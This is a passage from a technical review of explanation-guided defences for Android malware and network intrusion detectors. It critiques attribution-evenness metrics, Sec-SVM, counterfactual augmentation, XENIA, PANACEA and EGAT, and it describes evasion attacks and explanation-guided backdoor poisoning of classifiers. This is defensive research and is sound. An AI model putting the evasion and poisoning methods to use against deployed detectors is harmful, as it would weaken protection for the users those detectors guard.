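Gradient times input gave the same numbers for the four linear classifiers, as expected with an empty baseline. For the RBF kernel, it gave a correlation of 0.94 on Drebin and a similarly strong one on Tesseract.

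A linear classifier has the same plain gradient for every app, so its evenness is constant and can't correlate with robustness. The RBF kernel's gradient does vary between apps, but the rank correlation between its evenness and robustness was 0.41 on Drebin and −0.64 on Tesseract. Melis and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient gives no reliable information about robustness.

The link is clearly weaker on the newer collection. Melis and colleagues write that every Tesseract result for the two better methods had a p-value below 0.01, but their table contradicts this. For ridge regression with $\mathcal{E}_2$, it lists a rank correlation of only 0.08 and gives the p-value only as below 0.1.

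These correlations are less useful for choosing a detector than they seem. In a linear classifier, the score after an attack is the original score plus the most negative weights among the features the app lacked. Those weights are nearly the same for every app, so apps differ in robustness mainly because they start at different scores. The four linear rows of the table therefore mostly show that malware with even attributions tends to start further above the threshold. This could help an analyst find the malware that is easiest to disguise, but it doesn't show which of two detectors is safer.

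For that choice, the methods rank in the opposite order on the toy detectors. The plain gradient differs between the two detectors, but gradient times input gives the malware the same attributions in both, even though one detector can be evaded with one addition and the other takes three.

Melis and colleagues also related average evenness to each classifier's detection rate under attacks that added 1 to 50 features. The association was again significant for Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but there was little association for the plain gradient. This evidence comes from five classifiers, and one of them, Sec-SVM, was designed to be both even and robust.

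Their worked examples are mixed too. For malware from the Plankton family, the RBF classifier had an $\mathcal{E}_1$ of 0.61 and took 31 additions to fool, while Sec-SVM had 0.63 and took 39, which fits the hypothesis. But for malware from the FakeInstaller family, Sec-SVM's explanation was more even, at 0.73, and 31 additions fooled it.

### Even attributions without robustness, and the reverse

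Even if the correlation held across many classifiers, forcing attributions to be even might not make a detector robust. Sec-SVM is the best evidence that it might, because the researchers changed the weights and then measured the effect. But Sec-SVM bounds every weight, and requiring attributions to be even is a much looser constraint.

Suppose the first toy detector's three suspicious features had weights of 4/3 each, instead of 2, 1 and 1. The malware would still score 2, and its gradient-times-input attributions would be equal, with both metrics at 1 over the features present. But adding h1, with its weight of −3, would still be enough to evade detection. Melis and colleagues suggest a training penalty for uneven attributions as future work, and such a penalty could produce this detector.

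A detector can also be robust when its attributions are very uneven. If all four harmless weights are 0, the detector is monotonic, meaning that adding features can never lower the score. An attacker who can only add features therefore can never succeed, but the plain gradient is less even than in either earlier detector, with an $\mathcal{E}_2$ of 0.29. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector can be decomposed into a mapping to some set of features and a monotonic detector on those features.

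Monotonic classifiers lose accuracy, however, because they can't use evidence that a sample is harmless. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) cites an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware that had many false positives and an average loss of 13% in detection rate.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, found a real case of this mismatch between evenness and robustness. They trained linear classifiers on keyword counts from PDF files and tested them against an attacker who could only raise the counts. One classifier resisted the attack better than the ordinary SVM, even though its weights were less even. They attribute this to the evenness measure covering all possible changes, when this attack could only make increases. They recommend a separate measure for each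 kind of manipulation.

The restriction also matters for Sec-SVM. Melis and colleagues let the attacker only add features, but the original Sec-SVM experiments also allowed removing features from the code. The tuning procedure there set tighter limits on negative weights than on positive ones, so the attack on Sec-SVM mostly removed features. The most frequent target was a call that looks up the phone's network operator, which appeared in 46% of the malware. A test that only adds features does not measure robustness to such removals.

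Evenness also helps only if the attacker is limited to a few changes. Demontis, Russu and colleagues explain this with results from robust optimisation. Against such an attacker, the best defence is to penalise the largest weight, which makes the weights more even. But if the attacker can shift every feature slightly, the best defence is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero. The absolute weights of each toy detector sum to 8, so an FGSM step just above 0.25 defeats both.

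Adversarial training can also make attributions less even in image classifiers. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in $\ell_{\infty}$-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) measured concentration with the Gini index, where higher values mean less even attributions. On ImageNet-100, which contains photographs, adversarial training with PGD raised the index for Integrated Gradients from 0.63 to 0.94. On CIFAR-100, which contains much smaller photographs, the index rose only from 0.61 to 0.67. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) treats the same effect as a benefit, because an explanation that names fewer features is easier to read. A developer who used evenness to choose among these models would tend to reject the adversarially trained ones.

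Melis and colleagues therefore limit their claim to sparse attacks on 0/1 features. A network-flow or Windows detector with many numerical features may face an intermediate case, where one edit to a file changes several measurements by different amounts and neither rule automatically applies.

Using SHAP to measure evenness would add another source of variation. With the background frequencies from the first section, the SHAP values of the two toy detectors have the same $\mathcal{E}_2$, 0.44, although $\mathcal{E}_1$ rises from 0.50 to 0.70. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) found that the features describing byte counts, strings and byte entropy were strongly correlated in two collections of Windows programs, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS. When features are this correlated, the choice of SHAP settings alone could change an evenness score.

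### How bounded weights did in later tests

Later work has tested Sec-SVM on newer apps and against stronger attacks. *Intriguing Properties* used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. Before any attack, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), while Sec-SVM detected only 4,108 (69%). This loss is much larger than the slight one in the original study. These counts use a threshold of 0, so a lower threshold might catch some of the missed malware while also causing more false alarms.

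The attack in that study worked in problem space by transplanting code from benign apps. Excluding apps on which the analysis software crashed, it produced an evasive version of every malicious app for both classifiers, usually in under two minutes. The attack had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, but one piece of transplanted code brings many features with it, and the altered apps looked much the same overall whichever classifier was targeted. Counting changed features, as the original Sec-SVM evaluation did, therefore overstates how much work the defence creates for an attacker.

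A 2025 competition on Android malware provides a more recent comparison, with training apps from 2017 to 2019 and test apps from 2020 to 2022. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report the results in *DeepTrust*, which also presents their winning entry. DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of adversarially trained neural networks, and a set of conditions determines which network's answer is used. The table gives the percentage of malware detected. In the middle columns, the attack edits feature vectors directly, and in the last column, it alters the apps themselves.

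| Detector | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | Altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, ordinary SVM | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| Network, weaker adversarial training | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 | not tested |
| Network, stronger adversarial training | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 | not tested |
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 77.7 |

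Bounding the weights clearly helps a linear model, and it lowers detection by only about two points here. Sec-SVM matches the network with weaker adversarial training, which is impressive for such a simple method. But after 25 changes, four fifths of the samples it had detected still evade it. The network with stronger adversarial training did much better, although its false-alarm rate of 1.7% exceeded the competition's limit of 1%.

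The results on altered apps are harder to reconcile with evenness as a general guide to robustness. C-PCT, a neural network designed to keep its correct predictions when developers update it, detected 35.8% of the altered apps, three times as many as Sec-SVM, even though it had no special protection against uneven weights. However, it detected only 59% of unaltered malware. Sec-SVM also coped slightly worse with drift than Drebin, scoring 0.77 against 0.79 on a measure that averages performance over time.

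None of these tests measured how even the attributions were, so they bear on bounded weights and only indirectly on Melis and colleagues' metrics. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) comes closer. For each feature in a phishing detector, it compared how strongly the prediction responds to the feature with how much the feature's SHAP value changes under attack. It concludes that the same features dominate both measures. But its examples of features that strongly affect the prediction, such as insecure forms and the number of dashes in an address, differ from its examples of features whose SHAP values change most, which concern redirects and links to outside resources. The paper therefore gives only weak support to the idea that a model is more vulnerable through the features it relies on more.

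### What attackers learn from attributions

Attackers can use attributions too, and keeping the detector secret only partly protects it. Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020), in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, found that malware classifiers trained on different data and with different features still tended to rely on similar important features. An attacker can therefore learn something about a hidden classifier by computing attributions for a substitute. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that making classifiers easier to interpret may also make them easier to attack.

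Attributions can also help an attacker before the classifier is trained. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) used SHAP to guide data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading samples in the training data. The attacks succeeded against classifiers of Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps, and the planted samples were hard to detect because harmless software is so varied.

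More even weights reduce what an attacker can gain from attributions. Demontis, Melis and colleagues point out that if every weight had the same absolute size, an attacker who picked features to change at random would do just as well as one who used the attributions. Real detectors, including Sec-SVM, have less even weights than this, so Nadeem and colleagues advise developers to limit attackers' access to explanations. This is difficult when the analysts who use the detector need the same explanations.

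## Training data made from explanations: SHAP features, ensembles and counterfactuals

Melis and colleagues computed attributions for detectors that were already trained. Researchers at the University of Bari instead used explanations during training, in two methods, XENIA and PANACEA. Malik Al-Essa, first author on both papers, later compared adversarial training with a third method, which adds counterfactuals to the training data. All three papers report gains only in clean accuracy, so they don't show whether the explanations make a detector harder to evade.

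### XENIA trains a network on its own explanations

*An XAI-based adversarial training approach for cyber-threat detection* (AL-Essa, Andresini and colleagues, 2022) combines FGSM with SHAP, an explainable AI (XAI) method. The developer first makes FGSM copies of the training samples and trains a neural network with them. The developer then uses SHAP to explain the network's decisions on the samples from this stage. Each explanation has one number per feature, recording how that feature affected the decision, so it can serve as a new feature vector. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the network with this new information, continuing from the weights it has already learned.

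In the first section's toy example, the malware's original vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and its SHAP vector is (1.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.5, 0.15, 0.15, 0.2). The absence of h1 is only a 0 in the original vector, but its SHAP value of 1.5 makes it the second-strongest sign of malware, after s1.

It isn't obvious why training on SHAP values should help. They depend only on the sample and the network, so they can't contain any information about the sample that the original features lack. For a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value is just the original feature shifted and rescaled, so a second linear model could make exactly the same decisions from the SHAP values as from the original features.

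A deep network can benefit more, because the SHAP value of one feature can depend on the others. For example, a short connection might be suspicious only when there are many like it, and the SHAP value for duration can reflect that interaction. The SHAP values also add up to the first stage's score minus the base value, so the second stage can infer the first stage's prediction and learn where it tends to be wrong.

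These are reasons to expect better accuracy, which is the XENIA paper's stated aim. The paper reports that the method was effective at multi-class classification on two benchmark datasets, which are CICIDS17 (network flows) and CIC-Maldroid20 (Android apps) according to the XENIA code. The extra training could help by itself, so crediting SHAP with a gain would require comparing XENIA with the same adversarially trained network after equally long fine-tuning on the original features.

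The effect on robustness is harder to predict. An attacker who knows the design can attack the network and its SHAP step together as a single classifier. SHAP estimates based on random sampling are noisy and hard to differentiate, so a gradient attack might fail where an attack that only queries the detector would succeed. Testing only with FGSM, which is a gradient attack, could therefore make such a detector look safer than it is.

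### PANACEA keeps models that rely on different features

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, and it works best when the models make different mistakes. If three models each misclassify 20% of samples, a majority vote is wrong on only 10.4% when their errors are independent, but still on 20% when they all fail on the same samples.

In *PANACEA*, Al-Essa, Andresini and colleagues (2024) train a pool of neural networks with adversarial training, use explanations to measure which features matter to each one, and prune the pool so that the remaining networks rely on different features. They reason that such networks may recognise the signatures of different attacks.

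This requires a global explanation, which describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, whereas a SHAP vector describes one decision. PANACEA measures how the input features affect each network's accuracy. DALEX, one of the libraries its code uses, usually does this by shuffling one feature's values among the samples and recording how much the loss rises:

$$I_j = L\big(f, X^{(j)}, y\big) - L\big(f, X, y\big).$$

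Here $X$ is the dataset, $y$ its labels, and $X^{(j)}$ the same dataset with feature $j$ shuffled. The values for all the features form a profile of the model, and a developer can favor models whose profiles are far apart.

Choosing detectors that rely on different features could, in principle, also improve robustness. Suppose three malware detectors each have one weak point, a harmless-looking feature whose addition fools that detector alone. If the weak points differ, the attacker needs two additions to win a majority vote, rather than the single addition that would fool all three if they shared a weak point. Rosenberg and colleagues found that separately trained malware classifiers tend to rely on similar features, so training detectors separately may not be enough to give them different weak points.

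But different profiles don't guarantee different weaknesses. One intrusion detector might rely on total bytes and another on mean packet length. Their profiles would look quite different, yet an attacker who pads the packets changes both features. A better check would be to attack each model and count how many of the other models the altered samples also fool.

PANACEA's experiments used CIC-Maldroid20 and three network traffic datasets (NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS17). The paper reports that combining adversarial training, ensembles and explanations improved multi-class accuracy. As with XENIA, that result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. To show that they help, the ensemble chosen using explanations would need to outperform one of the same size chosen at random, and preferably also one chosen by how often the models disagree, which takes less computation to measure.

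The PANACEA experiments also compared four ways of making the training samples: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool (which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary) and LowProFool (which penalises changes to important features). According to Lobascio and colleagues, three of whom also worked on XENIA and PANACEA, training with FGSM generally gave the highest accuracy on clean data.

Lobascio and colleagues also explain why neither study measured robustness. Both studies altered feature vectors, had no way to turn the results back into working apps or traffic, and used them only for training. That is a good reason not to call the altered vectors realistic attacks, but the researchers could still have tested robust accuracy in feature space, as long as they made clear that the test was limited to feature space.

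### Counterfactuals as extra training samples

In *From Hardening to Understanding*, Al-Essa, Qatawneh and colleagues (2026) use explanations more directly. They generate counterfactuals for the training samples, keep the original labels and train a new network on the enlarged dataset, a method they call counterfactual augmentation. They compare it with an ordinary network and with networks trained on FGSM and PGD samples. All four networks have the same design, with three fully connected layers.

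The study uses two of PANACEA's datasets. NSL-KDD is an old benchmark that labels connections as normal traffic or one of four groups of attacks. Two of the groups are rare: remote-to-local (R2L) attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, and user-to-root (U2R) attacks, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights. The standard test set contains 37 types of attack, 16 of which are absent from the training data. Al-Essa and colleagues drew 100,000 flows for training and 100,000 for testing from the second dataset, a cleaned version of CICIDS17. About 80% of these flows are benign, and the rest belong to eight types of attack.

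For each training sample $x$, they look for the nearest feasible vector that the ordinary network $M$ puts in a different class:

$$\min_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{F}} \|\hat{x}-x\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_c M(\hat{x})_c \neq \arg\max_c M(x)_c .$$

The distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the features. The feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the vectors that meet domain constraints, such as non-negative values, the correct type for each feature, and known relationships between features. The search changes the sample in steps and moves it back into the feasible set after each one. It discards any result that breaks a constraint, lies too far from the original, or still has the old prediction after a fixed number of steps.

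This distance favours large changes to a few features over small changes to many. If fractional values are allowed, the smallest change that evades the toy detector is to raise h1 alone by slightly more than two thirds. FGSM changes all seven features, by a total of about 1.75. If values must be 0 or 1, the search adds only h1, the detector's weak point.

Al-Essa and colleagues scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and set the budget for the FGSM and PGD samples to 0.01. This can be a large change for a feature such as duration. If the longest connection in the training data lasted ten hours, 0.01 corresponds to six minutes. A change from 0 to 0.01 is meaningless for a yes/no feature, such as whether the user logged in as a guest.

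The paper also gives an odd step size for PGD: 10, which is a thousand times the budget. If the budget limits the change to each feature, as it does in FGSM, then the first step overshoots and the projection brings the sample back to exactly the FGSM result. Later steps can only jump between corners of the permitted region, so PGD loses the benefit of small steps. The 10 may have been meant as the number of steps, but as described, the PGD network is a poor example of PGD training.

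Al-Essa and colleagues also generated all the altered samples once, from the ordinary network, and then trained new networks on them. Even the networks called adversarially trained therefore had only one round of adversarial training. In Jurečková and colleagues' experiments, one round barely helped against the DCRat malware family.

### The same search explains, attacks and trains

A counterfactual that keeps its original label is, in form, a minimal adversarial example. Both come from searching for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and in both cases the developer assumes that the true class stays the same. If $\rho(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest feasible vector with a different prediction, then a fixed-budget attack with the same distance measure, the same feasible set and budget $\varepsilon$ can change the prediction exactly when $\rho(x)\le\varepsilon$.

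Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, had already used this connection in the other direction. They wanted to explain an intrusion detector's mistakes, so they took each misclassified connection $x_0$ and looked for the smallest change that would make the detector choose the correct class $\hat{y}$:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\;(\hat{x}-x_0)^\top Q\,(\hat{x}-x_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_k p(y=k\mid\hat{x})=\hat{y},\quad x_{\min}\le\hat{x}\le x_{\max}.$$

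The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for changing each feature, and the bounds are the lowest and highest values in the training data. The explanation is the difference between the original and the corrected connection. Marino and colleagues describe their method as a case of the general problem of crafting adversarial samples, and note that it can serve different purposes depending on the starting sample and the target class.

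| Starting sample | Required prediction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that the detector catches | Normal | Evasion |
| A sample that the detector gets wrong | The correct class | Marino and colleagues' explanation of the error |
| Any training sample | Any other class | Al-Essa and colleagues' extra training data |

Marino and colleagues tested the method on NSL-KDD without its two rare attack groups, using a linear classifier with 93.6% test accuracy and a neural network with 95.5%. Both sometimes mistook normal traffic for denial-of-service (DoS) attacks, which try to overwhelm a machine. For these errors, the explanations pointed to many connections to the same host, few successful logins and short durations. All of these misclassified connections had a duration of zero. When the classifiers labelled DoS attacks as normal, the explanations pointed to low error rates and successful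 logins.

Both an analyst and an attacker would find these explanations sensible. The second explanation suggests that a DoS attack should log in successfully and avoid connection errors. The corrected samples were also so close to the originals that they hid the originals in a two-dimensional plot. Very small changes, at least in feature space, were enough to change the detector's classification.

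The search in Al-Essa and colleagues' version can stop at any vector that changes the network's prediction, even if the new prediction is correct. If the ordinary network labels a U2R attack as normal, for example, the search may stop at a nearby vector that the network correctly labels U2R, just as Marino and colleagues' method would. Adding that vector to the training data gives the new network another easy U2R example but doesn't teach it to resist adversarial examples. FGSM avoids this problem because it always moves a sample in the direction that raises the loss for its true label. The rare classes are probably the most affected, because the ordinary network does worst on them.

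### When the original label no longer fits

Counterfactual augmentation differs from adversarial training mainly in which samples enter the training set. A counterfactual must satisfy the feasibility constraints and change the prediction, while an FGSM sample in this study had to do neither. Adversarial training added one altered copy of every original sample, which doubled the size of every class. The counterfactual search failed for some samples, and the counterfactuals it did find increased the rare classes by a larger proportion than the common ones.

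These differences between counterfactuals and adversarial examples are not inherent. A developer could also filter FGSM or PGD samples for feasibility, keep only the successful ones and balance the classes. Melis and colleagues' attack on Android detectors, for example, already includes feasibility constraints.

A counterfactual search has to change the prediction, so it may move a sample so far, even within its distance limit, that the original label becomes wrong. FGSM, by contrast, stops at its budget even if the prediction hasn't changed.

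The second toy detector, whose four harmless features each have a weight of −1, shows how this can happen. A search that can remove features as well as add them needs two changes to evade it instead of three, but every successful pair includes removing s1. If s1 is the permission to send text messages and the malware makes its money from premium-rate texts, the altered app can no longer do harm. Labelling it malware would train the next detector to flag harmless apps.

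The same thing can happen with network traffic. Marino and colleagues' classifiers associated DoS attacks with many connections to one host, so a search could turn a detected attack into "normal" traffic by lowering the number of connections until the traffic no longer overwhelms the host. The constraints that Al-Essa and colleagues list would not catch this, because a low connection count is valid. Al-Essa and colleagues describe the counterfactuals as preserving the label, but a flow can follow every protocol rule without being an attack.

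The opposite error is also possible, because the method makes counterfactuals of normal traffic too. Suppose the search adds connections to a normal sample until the network classifies it as a DoS attack, and the developer keeps the label "normal". If the new vector describes a real attack, the training data contains an attack labelled as harmless. Attackers have no reason to make normal traffic look malicious, so leaving the normal samples alone would avoid this risk with little loss of robustness. Lobascio and colleagues altered only the malware in their work on Windows programs.

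Feasibility constraints need to preserve the attack's purpose as well as the format of the data. For Android malware, allowing only additions achieves much of this. For network traffic, the developer would have to specify for each type of attack which features must stay above or below some level, or replay the altered traffic and check whether the attack still works. Marino and colleagues' simpler bounds keep each feature within the range of the training data but still permit combinations that never occur, such as operations with administrator rights in a session without a login.

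### Gains for rare attacks

Al-Essa and colleagues report a separate F1 score for each class. The table gives the best score for some of the classes.

| Dataset | Class | Best F1 | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Normal | 0.83 | PGD |
| NSL-KDD | R2L | 0.31 | Counterfactuals |
| NSL-KDD | U2R | 0.17 | Counterfactuals |
| CICIDS17 | PortScan | 0.87 | Counterfactuals |
| CICIDS17 | FTP-Patator | 0.97 | FGSM |
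| CICIDS17 | DoS GoldenEye | 0.44 | PGD |
| CICIDS17 | DoS Slowloris | 0.40 | Counterfactuals |
| CICIDS17 | DoS Slowhttptest | 0.47 | None (ordinary network) |

Counterfactuals raised F1 from the ordinary network's 0.22 to 0.31 on R2L and from 0.12 to 0.17 on U2R. Both scores are still poor. An F1 of 0.31 means that the network misses at least 69% of R2L attacks or that at least 69% of its R2L alerts are wrong. Together, the two gains add only 0.028 to the average F1 over the five classes.

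Small classes also make F1 unstable. If a class has 200 test samples and the network assigns 200 samples to it, a rise in F1 from 0.12 to 0.17 means ten more samples classified correctly. Training the network from a different random starting point could plausibly have the same effect. Al-Essa and colleagues used one data split and one random seed, and they acknowledge that this doesn't capture the variation between runs.

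If the gains are real, class balance might explain them just as well as counterfactuals do. Training a network on more R2L and U2R samples usually makes it predict those classes more often. The simplest control would copy the existing rare samples until each class is as large as it is with counterfactuals. A second control would use the same number of FGSM samples per class as counterfactuals. Without these controls, the comparison with adversarial training changes the kind of sample, the number of samples and the mix of classes all at once.

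A higher multi-class F1 also does not necessarily mean that fewer attacks get through. If the ordinary network labels an R2L attack as DoS, it still raises an alarm, but the mistake lowers the F1 of both classes. Correcting it helps the analyst who has to respond but makes no difference to the attacker, who succeeds only if the network labels the attack "normal".

The NSL-KDD result may still have some practical value, since many of the test attacks are of types the network never saw in training. Recognizing new attacks better is a useful improvement in clean accuracy, even if it isn't evidence that the network resists deliberate evasion.

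The result for Slowhttptest shows that both methods can do harm. Al-Essa and colleagues suggest that adversarial objectives sometimes distort the decision boundary, but the network trained on counterfactuals also scored below 0.47. Wrong labels are another possible cause. Slowhttptest and Slowloris are similar attacks that tie up a server by keeping connections open. The smallest change that turns Slowloris into another class may well produce an example very like Slowhttptest, which the method would then add to the training data labelled as Slowloris. The counterfactual network had the best score on Slowloris and a reduced score on Slowhttptest, as expected if the labels were wrong, though random variation could produce the same pattern.

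### How training changed the important features

Al-Essa and colleagues used DALEX to rank the 20 most important features in each network. On NSL-KDD, the same three features ranked highest in all four networks. They describe error rates and the number of connections for the destination host. Guest logins, a service-level error rate and attempts to switch to the administrator account ranked higher in the network trained on counterfactuals than in the others. These are plausible signs of R2L and U2R attacks.

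The larger share of rare attacks in the training data is a simpler explanation for the higher ranks than the one they give, because features that identify a class matter more when the class is more common. They argue that counterfactuals of rare attacks change precisely the few features that separate those attacks from normal traffic, and so lead the network to give those features more weight. But keeping the attack label on the changed samples should have the opposite effect. If the search removes an attempt to switch accounts and the sample is still labelled U2R, the network learns that U2R attacks can occur without such attempts, which makes the feature less informative.

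The rankings changed more on CICIDS17. The ordinary network and both adversarially trained ones relied heavily on the longest idle time, the protocol and the total time between packets in the backward direction. With counterfactuals, these dropped out of the top ten, and average packet size, variation in packet length, average backward segment size and the count of connection resets ranked highest. Al-Essa and colleagues see this as an improvement because they consider the new features harder to manipulate. That is doubtful for packet size and packet length, which an attacker can change by padding packets. An attacker can also partly control the idle time, so the change may only have replaced one weak point with another.

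Part of the change may not reflect a real difference in behaviour. Traffic features are often correlated, and shuffling one has little effect on performance if the network can get the same information from another. Two networks with nearly identical predictions can therefore have different rankings. Training several ordinary networks with different seeds would show how much the rankings vary without any change in method.

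Al-Essa and colleagues conclude that adversarial training largely preserves which features the network relies on. Lobascio and colleagues found otherwise for Windows malware. After FGSM training with a budget of 0.025, one feature from the file header ranked first or second by SHAP value for every group of malware, altered or unaltered. Before that training, two other features had ranked highest for most groups. Al-Essa and colleagues may have seen so little change because their budget was only 0.01, but the two studies also used different data and explanation methods.

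They also measured how far the altered samples lay from the originals after reducing the features to two dimensions. Counterfactuals lay closest on average and PGD samples farthest, which they take as a sign that counterfactuals are more realistic. But the method discards counterfactuals beyond a maximum distance, so the average includes only the close ones. PGD has the same budget as FGSM, so it can't change any single feature by more than FGSM does. Its greater distance in two dimensions must come from the direction of the changes.

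### Better clean scores don't show robustness

In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) give an example of models with nearly the same accuracy on unaltered traffic but different robustness to attack. They trained two kinds of recurrent neural network, LSTM and GRU, to sort network traffic into ten classes. On unaltered traffic, the LSTM was 96.14% accurate and the GRU 96.15%. Under the main FGSM attack, the LSTM's accuracy fell to 60.9% and the GRU's to 51.3%. A developer choosing by accuracy on unaltered traffic would have had no reason to prefer the LSTM.

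Of the tests for judging a defence, the 2026 comparison does best on including plain adversarial training, but its PGD settings and unequal numbers of samples weaken even that. It doesn't report accuracy under attack, whether at different attack strengths or against an adaptive attacker. All the altered samples are feature vectors. It also doesn't hold the false alarm rate fixed, so a higher F1 on a rare class could come with more false alarms on normal traffic.

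The way CICIDS17 was split may inflate the scores of all four networks. Al-Essa and colleagues drew the training and test flows at random from the same recordings, so flows from a single run of an attack tool probably ended up in both. NSL-KDD is a harder test in this respect because its test set contains new attack types, so the scores on its rare classes are low.

Al-Essa and colleagues could have measured robust accuracy in feature space with little extra work, because they already had the four networks and code for both attacks. They could have attacked each network on the test set, using its own gradients and several budgets, and rerun the counterfactual search on the finished networks. If the search needed larger changes than before, or failed more often, that would have shown that counterfactual augmentation made evasion harder, at least for that attack. Reusing the samples made from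 the ordinary network would not be enough, because the new networks were trained on samples of that kind.

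## Penalties on attributions during training

The methods in the previous section use explanations to prepare training data or to choose among finished networks. A developer can also include the explanation in the loss, so that training penalises a network for relying on the wrong features. Two methods from 2026 combine such a penalty with adversarial training. Their developers measured accuracy under attack, but only on photographs.

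Both methods build on the penalised loss from the first section, with the prediction error now measured on an altered sample:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(\Phi(x),M(x)\big).$$

An attribution penalty depends on two conditions that are not easy to meet in security. Someone has to decide what the desired attribution $M(x)$ should be, and a small distance between it and the model's attribution $\Phi(x)$ has to mean that the model relies on the right features.

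### Penalising gradients, or altering the features

The penalty goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. People mark the features that should be irrelevant to a training sample, and training then shrinks the gradients there:

$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\sum_n\big\|m^{(n)}\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x^{(n)})\big\|^2 .$$

The mask $m^{(n)}$ is 1 for the irrelevant features of sample $n$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The penalty sets no target for the gradients of relevant features, because these should often be small far from the decision boundary and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

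Ross and colleagues decided against altering the irrelevant features during training and requiring the prediction to stay the same. That approach would have needed rules for altering the features in each domain. Security developers already have such rules because they need them to generate realistic attacks.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, compared the two approaches on images with known misleading features. Their alternative runs PGD only on the irrelevant pixels. The table gives each network's accuracy, in percent, on its worst class or group. In the first dataset, a coloured patch beside each handwritten digit indicates the correct label during training but a wrong one in the test. In the others, the misleading feature is the background behind a leaf or a coloured patch beside a skin lesion.

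| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| PGD on irrelevant pixels | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

Altering the pixels worked better than the gradient penalty on all three datasets. Combining the two methods helped a lot on the digits, where half of every image is irrelevant and there are too many pixels for PGD to search well.

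Heo and colleagues also show how this gets worse as the number of irrelevant features grows. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features each reveal the label exactly and one relevant feature reveals it with noise of variance $1/K$. A linear model trained on randomly altered copies gives the relevant feature a weight of only $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, the weight is 0.5 for ten irrelevant features and about 0.01 for a thousand. Drebin has far more than a thousand features, so a penalty might be useful there even for a developer who can generate good attacks.

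### EGAT's four terms

Chen and colleagues' method, Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training (EGAT), minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cls}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{egl}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}} .$$

The classification loss $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the ordinary prediction error on unaltered images. The adversarial term compares each image with its PGD copy:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)+0.2\,\big\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big\|_2 .$$

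The stability penalty has two parts. The KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities move, and the other part measures how far the Grad-CAM heat map moves. Some methods use such a penalty mainly to protect the explanation.

The guidance term $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{egl}}$ is the cross-entropy between the heat map and the desired map $M(x)$. Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as $M(x)$, so people don't have to outline the object. They argue that the copy brings out contrast and object boundaries. But it records brightness, so for a black dog on a white floor it marks the floor as important.

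The last term, $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}}$, uses a blend of two images of the same class. It penalises the model for misclassifying the blend and for producing a heat map that differs from the two original maps blended in the same way. It also penalises the total attribution, which keeps the maps compact.

### What the 37% refers to

Chen and colleagues tested EGAT on two image collections. VLCS has about 25,000 photographs of five kinds of object from four sources, and Terra Incognita has about 11,000 wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. The main attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.02. The baselines were an ordinary network and six methods that aim to improve robustness, explanations or consistency across data sources.

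The EGAT paper reports 37% better adversarial accuracy for 16% more training time but doesn't name the baseline for either figure. The 37% is consistent with a difference in percentage points on VLCS, where EGAT correctly classified 62.8% of attacked images, averaged over the four sources, and the best baseline 25.9%. The relative gain would be about 142%. On Terra Incognita, the gap was 28 percentage points.

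The 16% is a relative increase in training time per epoch. PGD needs several extra passes through the network for every image, so the comparison is probably with another slow method rather than with ordinary training.

The baselines don't include plain adversarial training with PGD, the most important comparison here. The closest substitute is an ablation in which Chen and colleagues remove the guidance term, which raises average accuracy under attack across all eight image sets from 56.5% to 58.1%. Removing the adversarial term instead sharply lowers accuracy. On Terra Incognita, it falls from 50.1% to 21.5%, not far above the ordinary network's 10.5%.

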